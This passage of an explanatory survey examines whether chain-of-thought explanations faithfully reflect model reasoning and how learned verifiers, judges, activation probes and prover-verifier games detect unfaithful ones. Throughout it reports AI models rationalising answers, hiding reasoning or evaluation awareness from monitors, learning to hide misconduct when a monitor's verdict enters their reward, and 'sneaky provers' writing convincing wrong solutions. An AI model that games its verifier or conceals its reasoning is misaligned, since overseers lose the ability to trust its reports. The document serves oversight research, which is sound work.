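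OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model read Astra's chain of thought and tried to infer what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had changed its answer. At most lengths of reasoning, this was harder than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly so. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length, as expected from the argument from difficulty. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text.

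In two of the tests, the gap remained even at greater lengths. Judging by its name, one of them measures how a patient's opinion affects answers to health questions. The added information changed Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale". This is an example of case D in a leading model of 2026. Yet Astra's final answers to these questions cited the added information more often than Sol's did, so in this respect Astra disclosed more outside its chain of thought.

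OpenAI attributes these changes to causes other than recurrent depth. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring chains of thought is "progressively diminishing" for three reasons: models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improvements in basic training have made them much smarter without any written reasoning. In the system card, OpenAI says it is confident that the architecture did not cause one related change, Astra's greater control over the content of its chain of thought, but does not say how much recurrent depth adds to what Astra can do without writing. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this account. But if the account is correct, the problem is harder to avoid, because a developer can decline to use recurrent depth but will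 not want to stop making models more capable.

The UK AI Security Institute measured how difficult a competition mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any reasoning. It expressed difficulty as a length of time. Sol solved half the problems at 3.6 minutes, and Astra solved half at 30.9 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. If the figure is roughly right, a correct solution to a 20-minute problem is fairly good evidence that Sol relied on its written working, but not that Astra did, even if a verifier approves every step of both solutions.

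## Can a verifier be trained to recognise unfaithful explanations directly?

The verifiers described so far learned from labels for support, correct steps or right answers, but developers could instead train one on labels for faithfulness itself. In the 2025 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues propose doing this with pairs of chains of thought for the same prompt. The model used one chain in each pair to produce its answer, while the other is plausible but did not cause the answer. The verifier learns to tell them apart and succeeds if it can do so on new prompts.

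Researchers would make the second chain by deleting or altering a critical step in the first, or by writing a plausible distractor that would not lead to the same answer by itself. Barez and colleagues assume that such changes reduce or remove the text's causal influence. The edited text cannot have influenced the answer, because the model answered before anyone edited it, but it can still be a fair account of what the model did. If researchers delete the line in case A that converts 85 minutes into an hour and 25 minutes, the rest still truthfully reports that the model put the arrival at 11:05, yet they would label it unfaithful for training.

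The "faithful" label on the first chain is also an assumption, because a model's own chain of thought may leave out what decided its answer, as in case D. The verifier would then learn to classify such chains as faithful. A test of whether the answer depends on the text, such as CIR, could filter out some of these chains.

A bigger problem is that the verifier could sort the pairs without learning anything about faithfulness. An altered step usually no longer follows from the earlier ones, and a distractor by definition does not lead to the answer, so the verifier could sort the pairs just by checking whether each explanation supports its answer. Neither method produces an explanation like case D, which supports the answer well but played no part in producing it. The verifier might also learn to detect signs of editing, such as a jump where a step is missing or a change of style where someone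 rewrote one. Paraphrasing both chains would hide some of these signs, but then neither chain would be the text the model used.

Barez and colleagues write that verifiers can identify some chains of thought that did not cause the answer, but struggle with new patterns of reasoning and "may themselves be unfaithful". For example, a verifier might reject an explanation because of its length, then write a critique attributing the rejection to a gap in the logic.

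### Labels from human readers

Researchers can also look for unfaithful explanations that models produce naturally, instead of making them. *FaithCoT-Bench* contains over 1,000 chains of thought that four models wrote in answer to questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two experts labelled each chain independently, discussed the ones they disagreed on or were unsure about, and discarded any they could not settle. Their final agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97, depending on the domain), but the discussion and discarding would have raised it.

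The experts saw only the text, so they looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness. The most common sign, at 24%, was a skipped step, which weakens the support for an answer but is poor evidence of how the model reached it, because a model can do an easy step without writing it down. Case D would pass as faithful because nothing in its text looks wrong. Human labellers can therefore identify explanations that look like rationalisations, but they can't detect the ones that seem sound.

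The benchmark compares two baselines with three families of detectors. Counterfactual methods change the chain of thought or the order of the options, then check whether the answer changes. Logit-based methods track the probabilities the model gives to its answer, so they work only on open models. Judges read the text. The table gives F1 scores for detecting unfaithful chains, averaged over the four domains and over the methods in each family. A detector gets a high F1 only if it finds most of the unfaithful chains with few false alarms.

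| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 40 | 40 | 26 | 23 |
| Perplexity (how predictable the text is) | 37 | 37 | – | – |
| Counterfactual (5 methods) | 46 | 39 | 34 | 38 |
| Logit-based (2 methods) | 41 | 44 | – | – |
| Judges (2 methods) | 70 | 66 | 54 | 43 |

The judges did best on average, but on Gemini's answers about biology, removing steps scored 66.7 and the better judge 42.5. That group had only about 40 chains. *FaithCoT-Bench* takes the judges' lower scores on GPT-4o mini and Gemini as a sign that stronger models write more deceptive explanations. Much of the drop probably occurs because F1 tends to fall when unfaithful chains are rarer, which is why random guessing also scores lower on these models. The judges beat guessing by 26 to 30 points on the other three models and by 20 on Gemini, so only Gemini's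 chains seem harder to judge.

The judges also have an advantage over counterfactual methods, because they rely on the same signs in the text as the human annotators did. Counterfactual methods measure whether the answer depends on the text, so when their results disagree with the human labels, either the results or the labels could be wrong.

### Wrong answers and unfaithful explanations

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, reanalysed the benchmark and found that its labels are closely tied to whether the answer is right. They scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random unfaithful chain as more suspicious than a random faithful one. Guessing scores 0.5. A detector that used only whether the answer was wrong scored 0.70, higher than any of the automatic measures they tried.

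On these labels, checking support with an entailment classifier gave almost no information about faithfulness. The classifier checked whether each step followed from the question and the earlier steps, and its average entailment score had an AUROC of 0.49. Counting the unsupported steps gave an AUROC of 0.57, about the same as counting all the steps.

GPT-4o mini, judging without seeing the correct answers, scored 0.78. It did better on chains with correct answers (0.83) than on chains with wrong ones (0.68), where it had to distinguish mistaken but faithful reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. In the released data, 233 of the 340 unfaithful chains (69%) had wrong answers, although the benchmark's paper reports 204 of 389 (52%). Angdembay and colleagues point out that the annotators could probably see which answers were wrong. If so, the annotators may have been more suspicious of those chains,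 which could explain part of the link between wrong answers and unfaithfulness.

The strangest result came from measuring how much the answer's probability changes when a step is deleted. A large change is supposed to indicate faithfulness, but the AUROC was 0.35, so annotators tended to call the chains with larger changes unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved a problem can solve it again with a step missing, while a model that was rationalising cannot. They may be right, but the same result could appear if the annotators often misjudged which chains the models relied on.

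### Labels from another model

Human labels are slow to collect, so some researchers use a judge to produce labels instead. *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt for this purpose. The prompt defines a step as faithful if it "accurately reflects the model's internal reasoning step", but the judge receives only the question, the right answer, the model's answer and the chain of thought. The detailed criteria cover things a reader can see, such as logical coherence and accurate calculation. An arithmetic error counts as unfaithful, so a judge that followed the prompt would reject case C even if the model really did treat 85 minutes as an hour and a half.

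The prompt lets the judge answer "uncertain" when the text doesn't give enough information to decide. Lv and colleagues also say they are interested in "observable faithfulness", meaning reasoning that is valid, grounded in evidence and consistent with the answer. This is closer to having correct steps that support the answer than to faithfulness in the usual sense.

When three judges labelled about 1,500 steps under a similar rubric, their average verdict agreed with the human experts nearly as well as two experts agreed with each other (kappa 0.79 versus 0.84). Judges can therefore replace human readers for this task, but they cannot catch anything a human reader would miss.

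### Labels known by construction

Researchers can also design a task so that they know what caused the answer. *CoT Faithfulness Annotation Guidelines*, written for people who check one such dataset, gives the example of asking a model who won the most medals at the 1988 Olympics and adding that a professor said Michael Phelps. Phelps was three at the time, so a model that gives this answer almost certainly took it from the hint. A judge labels passages where the model admits following the hint or attributes its answer to something else, and people check the labels.

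Unlike a reader's opinion, this kind of label can identify an explanation that conceals where the answer came from, even when the text is convincing. But the label covers only the hint and does not show whether the rest of the explanation is accurate. By Zaman and Srivastava's argument, leaving out the hint may also make an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful. If every faithful example in the training data mentions a hint, a verifier can learn to look for the mention, and it would then reject case A, which had no hint.

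A companion guide, also called *CoT Faithfulness Annotation Guidelines*, covers tasks in which a model must have gone through certain steps to get the right answer. In its example, the model starts at point A of a small network and always takes the link with the lowest number until it can go no further:

- A to B: 5
- A to C: 2
- C to B: 1
- B to D: 1
- B to E: 3

The correct path is A, C, B, D. People label whether passages in the chain of thought describe these moves. These labels show where an explanation includes a necessary step, but they cannot show that the model used what it wrote. Some steps that look necessary can also be skipped. Every path in this network passes through B, so a model can see that the answer is D without working out how to get from A to B. A larger network would have fewer such shortcuts.

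A wrong hint makes the cause of an answer fairly certain, but it cannot produce case D, in which the answer is right. So Angdembay and colleagues took problems that a model had got wrong, asked them again with a hint at the right answer, and kept the replies in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. But the models got 59% of the same problems right when asked again with no hint, so luck, rather than the hint, may explain many of the switches.

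### Do artificial examples carry over?

Angdembay and colleagues also tested whether a detector trained on artificial examples can recognise natural ones. They had seven open models either solve a mathematics problem or justify a correct answer they were given. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell the two kinds of text apart. The probes did better than chance for all seven models.

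The probes failed on natural examples. The researchers applied the probes for Llama and Qwen to those models' chains of thought in *FaithCoT-Bench*, where the average AUROC ranged from 0.43 to 0.56, no better than chance. Probes trained on the hinted replies reached 0.62 on Llama's wrong answers but stayed near or below 0.5 for Qwen. When the researchers used hinted logic questions rather than mathematics, the probes instead worked for Qwen but not for Llama.

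This counts against the proposal to train on artificial pairs, but only indirectly, because the probes read internal activity and the proposed verifier would read text. The human labels are also imperfect, so a probe that correctly recognised hidden rationalisation would get no credit for cases the annotators had missed.

### Verifiers that read internal activity

Cases A and D have the same text, but the model's internal activity should differ between them. A transformer represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and a verifier can take these activations as input.

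Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, built a verifier of this kind called VERITAS. It splits each chain of thought into fifths and averages the activations in each fifth, sampled at the ends of sentences and clauses, separately for each layer. For questions that have both a faithful and an unfaithful chain, the researchers compute the average difference at layer *ℓ* and part *p*:

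Δ(*ℓ*, *p*) = average of [*h*(*ℓ*, *p*) for the faithful chain − *h*(*ℓ*, *p*) for the unfaithful chain]

The Jacobian lens estimates how an activation affects the words the model later produces, and gives each word a direction among the activations. The researchers keep the five words whose directions best match each difference. Words that marked faithful chains in one dataset included "text", "provided" and "assess". For a new chain, VERITAS measures how strongly the activations match these words, where the matches occur, and how they change across layers and parts of the text. A logistic regression turns these measurements into a probability that the chain is faithful.

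The test data were the four parts of *FaithCoT-Bench* and BonaFide. BonaFide contains 1,016 chains of thought from ten models that had followed a wrong hint, and 87.5% of these chains do not mention that the model followed the hint. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on faithful chains and the accuracy on unfaithful chains, so guessing scores 50%. The activations came from Qwen3-4B.

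| Method | BonaFide | Algebra | Logic | Misconceptions | Biology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | 85.2% | 76.5% | 71.9% | 76.8% | 64.1% | 74.9% |
| Answer tracing (logit-based) | 63.1% | 66.8% | 70.9% | 72.2% | 54.5% | 65.5% |
| Probe on the last token | 81.9% | 73.0% | 56.1% | 55.9% | 51.7% | 63.7% |
| Judge | 58.1% | 67.3% | 60.6% | 57.1% | 44.4% | 57.5% |

With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, VERITAS averaged 73.7%. In the abstract, the researchers give its gain over the judge as 28.4%, which does not follow from the scores they report. When they trained it on one part of *FaithCoT-Bench* and tested it on another, it kept 88 to 90% of its balanced accuracy, losing roughly a third of its advantage over guessing.

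The judges were weak baselines. They had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and one scored 43% on BonaFide even though the task was only to detect whether the chain of thought disclosed the use of a hint. Angdembay and colleagues' GPT-4o mini judge had an AUROC of 0.78 on *FaithCoT-Bench*. VERITAS averaged 0.77 across the benchmark's four parts with Qwen3's activations and 0.71 with Llama's. The comparison is rough because the judge's score pools all the chains, but it gives little reason to think that VERITAS beats a better judge that reads only the text.

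VERITAS also does not use the activations that produced the answer. Wang, He and colleagues gave each question and finished chain of thought to Qwen3 or Llama and recorded that model's activations as it processed the text, but other models had written most of the chains. The same question and text always produce the same activations in the same model, so VERITAS would give cases A and D the same score. To tell them apart, a verifier would need the answering model's own activations, recorded with the note still in the prompt.

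Some evidence suggests that a model's activations add to what a judge can get from the text. Angdembay and colleagues trained a probe on Llama's activations as it processed its own text, using 144 chains in which it had reached a wrong answer. The probe's scores were almost unrelated to the judge's, and combining the two gave slightly better results than the judge alone. But the labels came from people who had seen only the text, so the improvement was in predicting their opinion, which may not be the same as detecting unfaithfulness.

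### When the activity is right and the explanation is wrong

A verifier might find the right information in a model's activity even though the explanation says something else. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, trained small language models to explain pieces of code and to tag facts about them, such as how the running time grows with the size of the input. A program supplied the correct facts. The loss had three terms:

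*L* = *L*(text) + *λ*₁ *L*(tags) + *λ*₂ *L*(activity)

The last term is small when a simple classifier can read the correct facts from the model's average activation over the explanation. The classifier recovered the facts 98.6% of the time with this term and 28.6% without it. But the written explanations remained useless. For a function that sorts a list, the model tagged the running time correctly but wrote, "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass." In a controlled rerun, the explanations gave the right running time in about 18% of cases, less than the one third expected from guessing among the three options.

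The researchers partly built in this gap by training the models on explanations that did not match the code. Even so, increasing *λ*₂ from 1 to 10,000 did not improve the text. The classifier could already read the facts almost perfectly, so the last term had almost nothing left to correct, and that term never scored the explanation's words. A verifier that checks only whether the activity contains the right facts would approve these explanations. To catch the mismatch, it would have to compare the activity with what the explanation says.

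One way to make that comparison is to translate the activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model to describe an activation in text and another to reconstruct the activation from that text, with both rewarded for an accurate reconstruction. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. However, the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful, so they need checking too. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team now sees a more urgent need to improve, test and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations, because models may be doing more of their reasoning without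 writing it down.

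## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy the verifier?

Developers can use a verifier in three ways. They can show its score to the explanation's readers. They can have the answering model write many explanations and keep the ones that score best, as Sanyal and colleagues did before taking a vote. Or they can use the score as a reward during training, which makes the answering model more likely to write whatever scored well.

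Showing a verifier's score does not change the explanations, but using it to choose among them changes which ones the reader sees. The more bad explanations there are to choose from, the more likely the verifier is to accept at least one. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of bad explanations, and a model writes 40 explanations for one question, all of them bad. If the verifier's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The 5% error rate still holds for each bad explanation, because the model would have written the same 40 without the verifier.

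Training a model to satisfy a verifier can change the verifier's error rate. Tests of a verifier usually measure its accuracy on explanations from models that were not trained to satisfy it. When the verifier's score is used as the reward, a bad explanation that passes gets the same reward as a good one, so training reinforces both.

Suppose 10% of a model's explanations are good, and the verifier accepts 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 explanations, it accepts 90 good and 45 bad, so two-thirds of the accepted explanations are good. The model then trains against this verifier until half of its bad explanations pass. If the share of good explanations and their acceptance rate stay the same, the verifier now accepts 90 good and 450 bad, so one-sixth of the accepted explanations are good.

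| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanations accepted | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Bad explanations accepted | 45 of 900 | 450 of 900 |
| All explanations accepted | 135 | 540 |
| Share of accepted explanations that are good | 67% | 17% |

In this invented example, the verifier's approval rate rises from 13.5% to 54% even though training produces no more good explanations than before. A developer who looked only at the verdicts might think that the explanations had improved. Real training may well produce more good explanations, since writing one is a way to pass. But if half of the bad explanations pass, the share of good ones would have to rise from 10% to about 53% for an accepted explanation to be as likely to be good as it was before training.

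Rewarding support can also make explanations less faithful, even if the verifier makes no mistakes about support. A model that behaves as in case E earns nothing for its truthful explanation, so training pushes it toward case A or case D, which both earn the same reward. Researchers have found that models can learn to hide misconduct from a monitor when the monitor's verdict is part of their reward.

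### Rewarding only the answer

Developers could leave explanations out of the reward, but the model's reasoning may then become inconsistent with its answers. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions about images and videos. They started with a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, that had learned from worked examples. They then trained it with a reward based mainly on right answers, and had GPT-4o mini judge whether each chain of thought was consistent with its answer. Their method, ACRE, adds a reward for consistency.

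| Training | Accuracy, maths with images | Consistency, maths with images | Accuracy, expert video questions | Consistency, expert video questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 68.0% | 85.2% | 61.3% | 82.3% |
| Then rewarded for right answers | 70.4% | 81.3% | 60.8% | 79.7% |
| Then trained with ACRE | 71.5% | 87.5% | 65.6% | 82.8% |

The reward for right answers lowered consistency on both sets. It raised accuracy on the maths set and slightly lowered it on this video set, although average accuracy over all three video sets rose by 0.4 points. Human experts also judged 50 replies from each set. By their count, consistency fell by three replies on one set and two on the other. These drops are in the same direction as the judge's, but they are too small to confirm its figures.

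ACRE checks consistency by shuffling the answer options, giving the model the question again with the chain of thought it already wrote, and recording a second answer. It gives the highest reward to chains of thought that lead to the right answer both times. Suppose the options in the train example are (A) yes and (B) no, and the reasoning ends with "so the answer is B". After the shuffle, B means yes, so the model may choose the wrong answer by following its earlier reasoning. Reasoning that ends with an arrival at 11:05 avoids this problem because it doesn't refer to an option by its letter.

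ACRE raised average accuracy by 2.2 points on video and 1.5 points on mathematics, compared with rewarding right answers alone. Most of the video gain came from the expert questions, where accuracy rose by 4.8 points, while it rose by 0.3 and 1.5 points on the other two video sets.

By the shuffle test, however, rewarding right answers made the model's answer depend more on the content of its reasoning. On the expert video questions, the model gave the same answer after shuffling 31.4% of the time before reinforcement learning, 49.8% after training with this reward, and 74.6% with ACRE. The evidence that the reward weakens the link between reasoning and answer is therefore mixed, and judged consistency fell by only three or four points.

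ACRE's reward depends only on the answer key and the model's own second answer, so there is no outside verifier for the model to fool. However, the chain of thought can leak the answer. If it says only "The train does not arrive before 11:00", it leads to the same option however the options are ordered, so it can get the full reward without giving a reason.

### Rewarding support for the answer

In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) used an entailment model as part of the reward. Their models receive a question and a set of documents, and must either answer with citations or say that the documents do not contain the answer. In some replies, the decision contradicted the reasoning. For example, when asked who has scored the most goals in world football, one model concluded in its reasoning that it was Josef Bican, with 805 goals,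 but then told the user that it couldn't find an answer.

To discourage this, the researchers added the entailment model's score for how well the reasoning supports the decision to answer or refuse. They tested this with two small models on three datasets. The share of replies whose reasoning entailed the outcome rose by 8% on average. But the overall score for correct answers, appropriate refusals and good citations fell in five of the six tests, by 1.2% on average.

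The 8% gain is hard to interpret because an entailment model also measured it. Some of the gain may come from wording that such models tend to score highly. The reward also covers only the decision to answer or refuse. As the researchers describe it, reasoning that concludes the answer is Bican would support the decision to answer even if the model then named someone else. A model can also remove a mismatch between its reasoning and its decision by changing either one. In the football example, it could answer "Bican", or it could keep refusing and write reasoning that finds no answer. The separate reward for right answers favours the first option, but the entailment score does not.

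Another experiment in the same paper shows how strongly a model can respond when part of its reward is removed. The ordinary reward uses an entailment model to detect bad citations and penalizes correct statements that have them. When Sim and colleagues removed this penalty, two models began to answer almost every question, although the documents contained an answer to only 20.7% of the questions in one dataset and 29.5% in another. On the second dataset, the larger model's score for refusing appropriately fell from 68 to 23.

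Other researchers use an instructed judge instead of an entailment model. Xiao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Escape the Language Prior*, trained a model to answer questions about audio recordings with this reward:

reward = 2 × (right answer) + (correct format) + (consistent reasoning)

A judge that stays fixed throughout training determines the last term. It is instructed to reply "NO" if the reasoning contradicts the final answer or breaks off early, and "YES" otherwise. By design, only the first term depends on whether the answer is correct. A wrong answer in the correct format with consistent reasoning therefore earns 2 of the 4 available points. The judge would also have to approve reasoning that merely states the answer, since this neither contradicts the answer nor breaks off early.

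Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, give their judge a more demanding task. They train a model to notice false assumptions in questions about images, and the judge rewards coherent, relevant reasoning that "genuinely supports the final answer". The trained model correctly recognised whether a question contained a false assumption 79.5% of the time, compared with 75.9% for the original model. But it was also trained on worked examples and rewarded for right answers, and Li and colleagues did not test the judge's contribution separately. Xiao and colleagues' comparisons also concern other parts of their method, so neither paper gives much evidence about what a consistency judge adds.

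Yu and colleagues' joint reward has better evidence because they also checked for one way to game it. It rewards a model for a right answer and for reasoning from which another model can recover that answer.

### Rewarding supported steps

A single reward for the whole explanation does not identify which steps were good. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that judges each step. In this paper, a step is faithful if the required evidence supports it, so "faithful" is closer to "correct and relevant" than to a true report of how the model reached its answer.

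Each training question requires facts from several documents and comes with a list of those facts. For a question about when the writer of "Crazy Little Thing Called Love" died, the list contains the facts that Freddie Mercury wrote the song and that he died in 1991. Llama-3.3-70B, instructed to act as a judge, checks whether each sentence of the reasoning relies only on facts from the list. A sentence saying that Mercury was born in Zanzibar would fail, although it is true, because his birthplace is not on the list.

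FaithRL's best setting uses the verifier's verdicts to choose which steps of a reply the model learns from. In the usual method, the model writes a group of replies to each question, and training makes every word of an above-average reply more likely and every word of a below-average one less likely. With FaithRL's setting, only the supported steps of an above-average reply become more likely, and only the unsupported steps of a below-average reply become less likely. Training therefore doesn't reinforce unsupported steps that happened to lead to a correct answer, or discourage supported steps that came before a mistake at the end.

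FaithRL also changes the reward for the answer. Let *x*₀ be the share of questions the model got right before training and *y*₀ the share it got wrong, with refusals making up most of the rest:

- Right answer, or correct refusal: +*y*₀
- Refusal when the documents contain the answer: 0
- Wrong answer: −*x*₀

If the model started with 59.2% right and 16.3% wrong, the reward for a right answer is 0.163 and the penalty for a wrong one is 0.592. This discourages guessing, because on a question the model has correctly identified as answerable, answering raises its expected reward only if its chance of being right is above 0.592 / (0.592 + 0.163), or 78%.

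Gui and colleagues trained two small models and tested them on three sets of questions. On average, FaithRL gave 1.6 points more right answers and 4.7 points fewer wrong ones than two methods that reward only outcomes. The following results for one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, show what each part of the method contributes.

| Training | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary reward for right answers | 82.8% | 14.4% |
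| New answer reward only | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| Step checking only | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| Both | 82.4% | 7.3% |

Most of the reduction in wrong answers comes from the new answer reward, but that reward also lowered accuracy. Adding step checking restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, although step checking alone lowered accuracy by five points.

When a model was trained to satisfy the verifier, its share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. The share hardly changed with methods that reward only outcomes. The judge that produced these figures also shaped the training, so they don't show how much of the rise is real. Mathematics, which was not part of the training, provides some independent evidence. A language model compared each sentence with a reference solution and approved 74.1% of the verifier-trained model's steps on school problems, against 67.5% for a model trained on right answers.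 On harder problems, the figures were 52.3% and 45.2%.

A check in the paper's appendix suggests the opposite. The judge assessed the model's reasoning on the 39,876 training questions, and the number of replies in which every step was faithful to the evidence fell from 14,355 (36%) before training to 10,208 (26%) afterwards. The appendix does not explain the drop. Meanwhile, the number of replies that used all the required evidence rose from 10,288 to 15,392, so the trained model may be attempting more and occasionally adding an unsupported step. Even so, the 82.5% figure does not mean that four in five explanations are sound in every step.

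An advantage of FaithRL over methods that add a judge's score to the reward is that the judge's approval cannot by itself turn a wrong answer into a success. At most, it spares some steps from a penalty. However, the method needs a list of the required facts for every question, and most explanations that people want to check come without one.

### Prover–verifier games

All the judges and entailment models above stay fixed while the answering model trains, so a weakness the model finds at the start of training will still earn it reward at the end. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the verifier as well in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, aiming to make a model's solutions to school mathematics problems easier to check.

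The answering model, which they call the prover, plays two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing. A solution that fits the role always earns more than one that does not, whatever the verifier's score, so the sneaky prover cannot do well by giving right answers. Each round has two stages:

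1. The verifier trains on solutions from all the earlier rounds and learns to score correct ones above wrong ones.
2. The prover trains against the new verifier in both roles.

The next verifier trains on the wrong solutions that fooled the last one, so the same trick stops working and the sneaky prover has to find another. The right answers come from the problem set. The verifier and prover train on separate problems.

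OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows a sneaky prover's wrong solutions to the same word problem in different rounds of training. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the prover correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9 but then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, got 15 for Shawna, and correctly multiplied 15 by 5 to get 75. Checking the arithmetic would catch only the first error.

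The verifier was much smaller than the prover and used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training. It was small partly because it stood in for a person checking the work of a more capable model. A small verifier also cannot solve the problems itself, so it has to rely on the written solution. A large one could work out the answer and ignore the explanation, and training would then not reward the prover for writing clearly.

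Training the prover only for correct answers gave the highest accuracy, but people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors checking its solutions as checking those of a less heavily trained model. Training with the game gave about half the gain in accuracy and kept the solutions as easy to check as before. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax. Over the rounds of the game, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's.

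This is the best evidence that training against a verifier can help human readers, because people tested the result. It is also evidence of a danger, because the same training produced a "sneaky prover" that was better at misleading them. A developer can choose not to release that model, but its success shows that incorrect text that convinces a small verifier can also convince a person.

Kirchner and colleagues define a correct solution as one with the right final answer, so case C would count as correct. They also say that legibility is separate from explaining how the prover reasoned. The helpful prover could work out an answer one way and write up a different, more readable argument for it. They tested the game on only one set of problems, all with known answers.

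### Separating the solver from the writer

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. They train a solver only to get correct answers, then keep it fixed. They train a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier can check them. The translator must keep the solver's answer, while a "sneaky" version of it learns to write convincing solutions with wrong answers.

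On 1,024 school mathematics problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, and accuracy after translation was 56.9%. A model trained in the ordinary game was right only 22.3% of the time. That comparison probably exaggerates the accuracy lost by training a model to satisfy the verifier, because Kim and Lee did not let this model reason before writing its proof, which they suggest may be another main cause of its low accuracy. They also did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

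They call a translation "faithful" if it gives the same answer as the solver's solution. The method makes faithfulness in the usual sense harder to achieve, because the answer is already fixed when the translator starts and nothing in its reward requires its steps to match the solver's. The translator would do well in case D, where it could replace "the note says no" with a clear and correct sum.

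The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator still had to present those wrong answers. The verifier should have rejected these translations, but the accuracy figures do not show how often it did.

### Keeping the verifier's approval informative

Developers can respond to bad explanations that pass by retraining the verifier on the answering model's newest outputs, as in both games. In the earlier calculation, they would label some of the 450 bad explanations that passed and train the verifier to reject them. If the verifier went back to accepting only 5% of bad explanations, 67% of accepted explanations would again be good. This improvement would last only until the answering model trained against the new verifier, so developers have to repeat the process, then retrain the verifier once more after the answering model's training ends.

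Researchers can also reset the verifier to its original state before each round, as Kim and Lee do. They then train it on solutions from all the rounds so far, giving each round's solutions twice the weight of the previous round's. With three rounds of solutions, the newest make up four sevenths of the mixture. They keep the older solutions so that the verifier can still catch earlier tricks. In their experiment, the sneaky translator needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become harder to fool. But they report only two rounds, and a fresh verifier of the same type may have many of the same weaknesses as the old one.

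The third reply is to hold out a verifier whose scores never affect training. If the training verifier's approval rate rises and the held-out verifier's does not, the answering model has probably learned to exploit the training verifier. This check works less well the more the two verifiers make the same mistakes. Suppose the held-out verifier also accepts 90% of good explanations, and it checks the 540 that passed after training, of which 90 are good and 450 are bad. If it accepts 5% of the bad ones, it approves about 81 good and 23 bad, so 78% of its approvals are good. If it accepts half of the bad ones because the same tricks fool it, it approves 81 good and 225 bad, and only 26% are good.

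A verifier held out of training also becomes less reliable as a check the more it is used to choose between models. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one the verifier scores highest, that choice favors versions that benefit from the verifier's mistakes, though less strongly than training on the verifier's scores would.

Retraining the verifier requires correct labels for the model's new outputs, which are the ones most likely to mislead whoever labels them. In the prover-verifier games, an answer key provides the labels, because the verifier only has to predict whether the final answer is right. No such key exists for whether an explanation supports its answer, so people would have to supply those labels. Kirchner and colleagues found that people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as its training went on.

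## What can be guaranteed about a learned verifier?

Every error rate so far has come from a test, which covers only the explanations in it. Using learning theory, researchers can sometimes prove that a verifier trained in a certain way will probably make few mistakes on explanations nobody has checked. In a 2025 paper, Balcan and colleagues worked out what such proofs can establish. They use the definition from the first section, in which a verifier answers yes or no to each step, given the problem and the earlier steps.

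### How many examples a verifier needs

Training starts with a set *H* of candidate verifiers, one of which is assumed to be perfect. Each training example is a problem with a chain of thought, labelled either as correct or with the position of its first faulty step. The examples are a random sample from a fixed source, such as one model answering one kind of question. A verifier is right about a sound chain if it approves every step, and right about a faulty chain if it stops at exactly the first faulty step. The learner picks any candidate that is right about every training example. The number of examples it needs is:

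*m* = (1/ε) × (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ))

Here |*H*| is the number of candidates, ε is the highest acceptable error rate on new chains from the same source, and δ is the acceptable risk that an unlucky sample leads to a worse verifier. With a billion candidates and both ε and δ set to 0.01:

*m* = 100 × (20.72 + 4.61) ≈ 2,533

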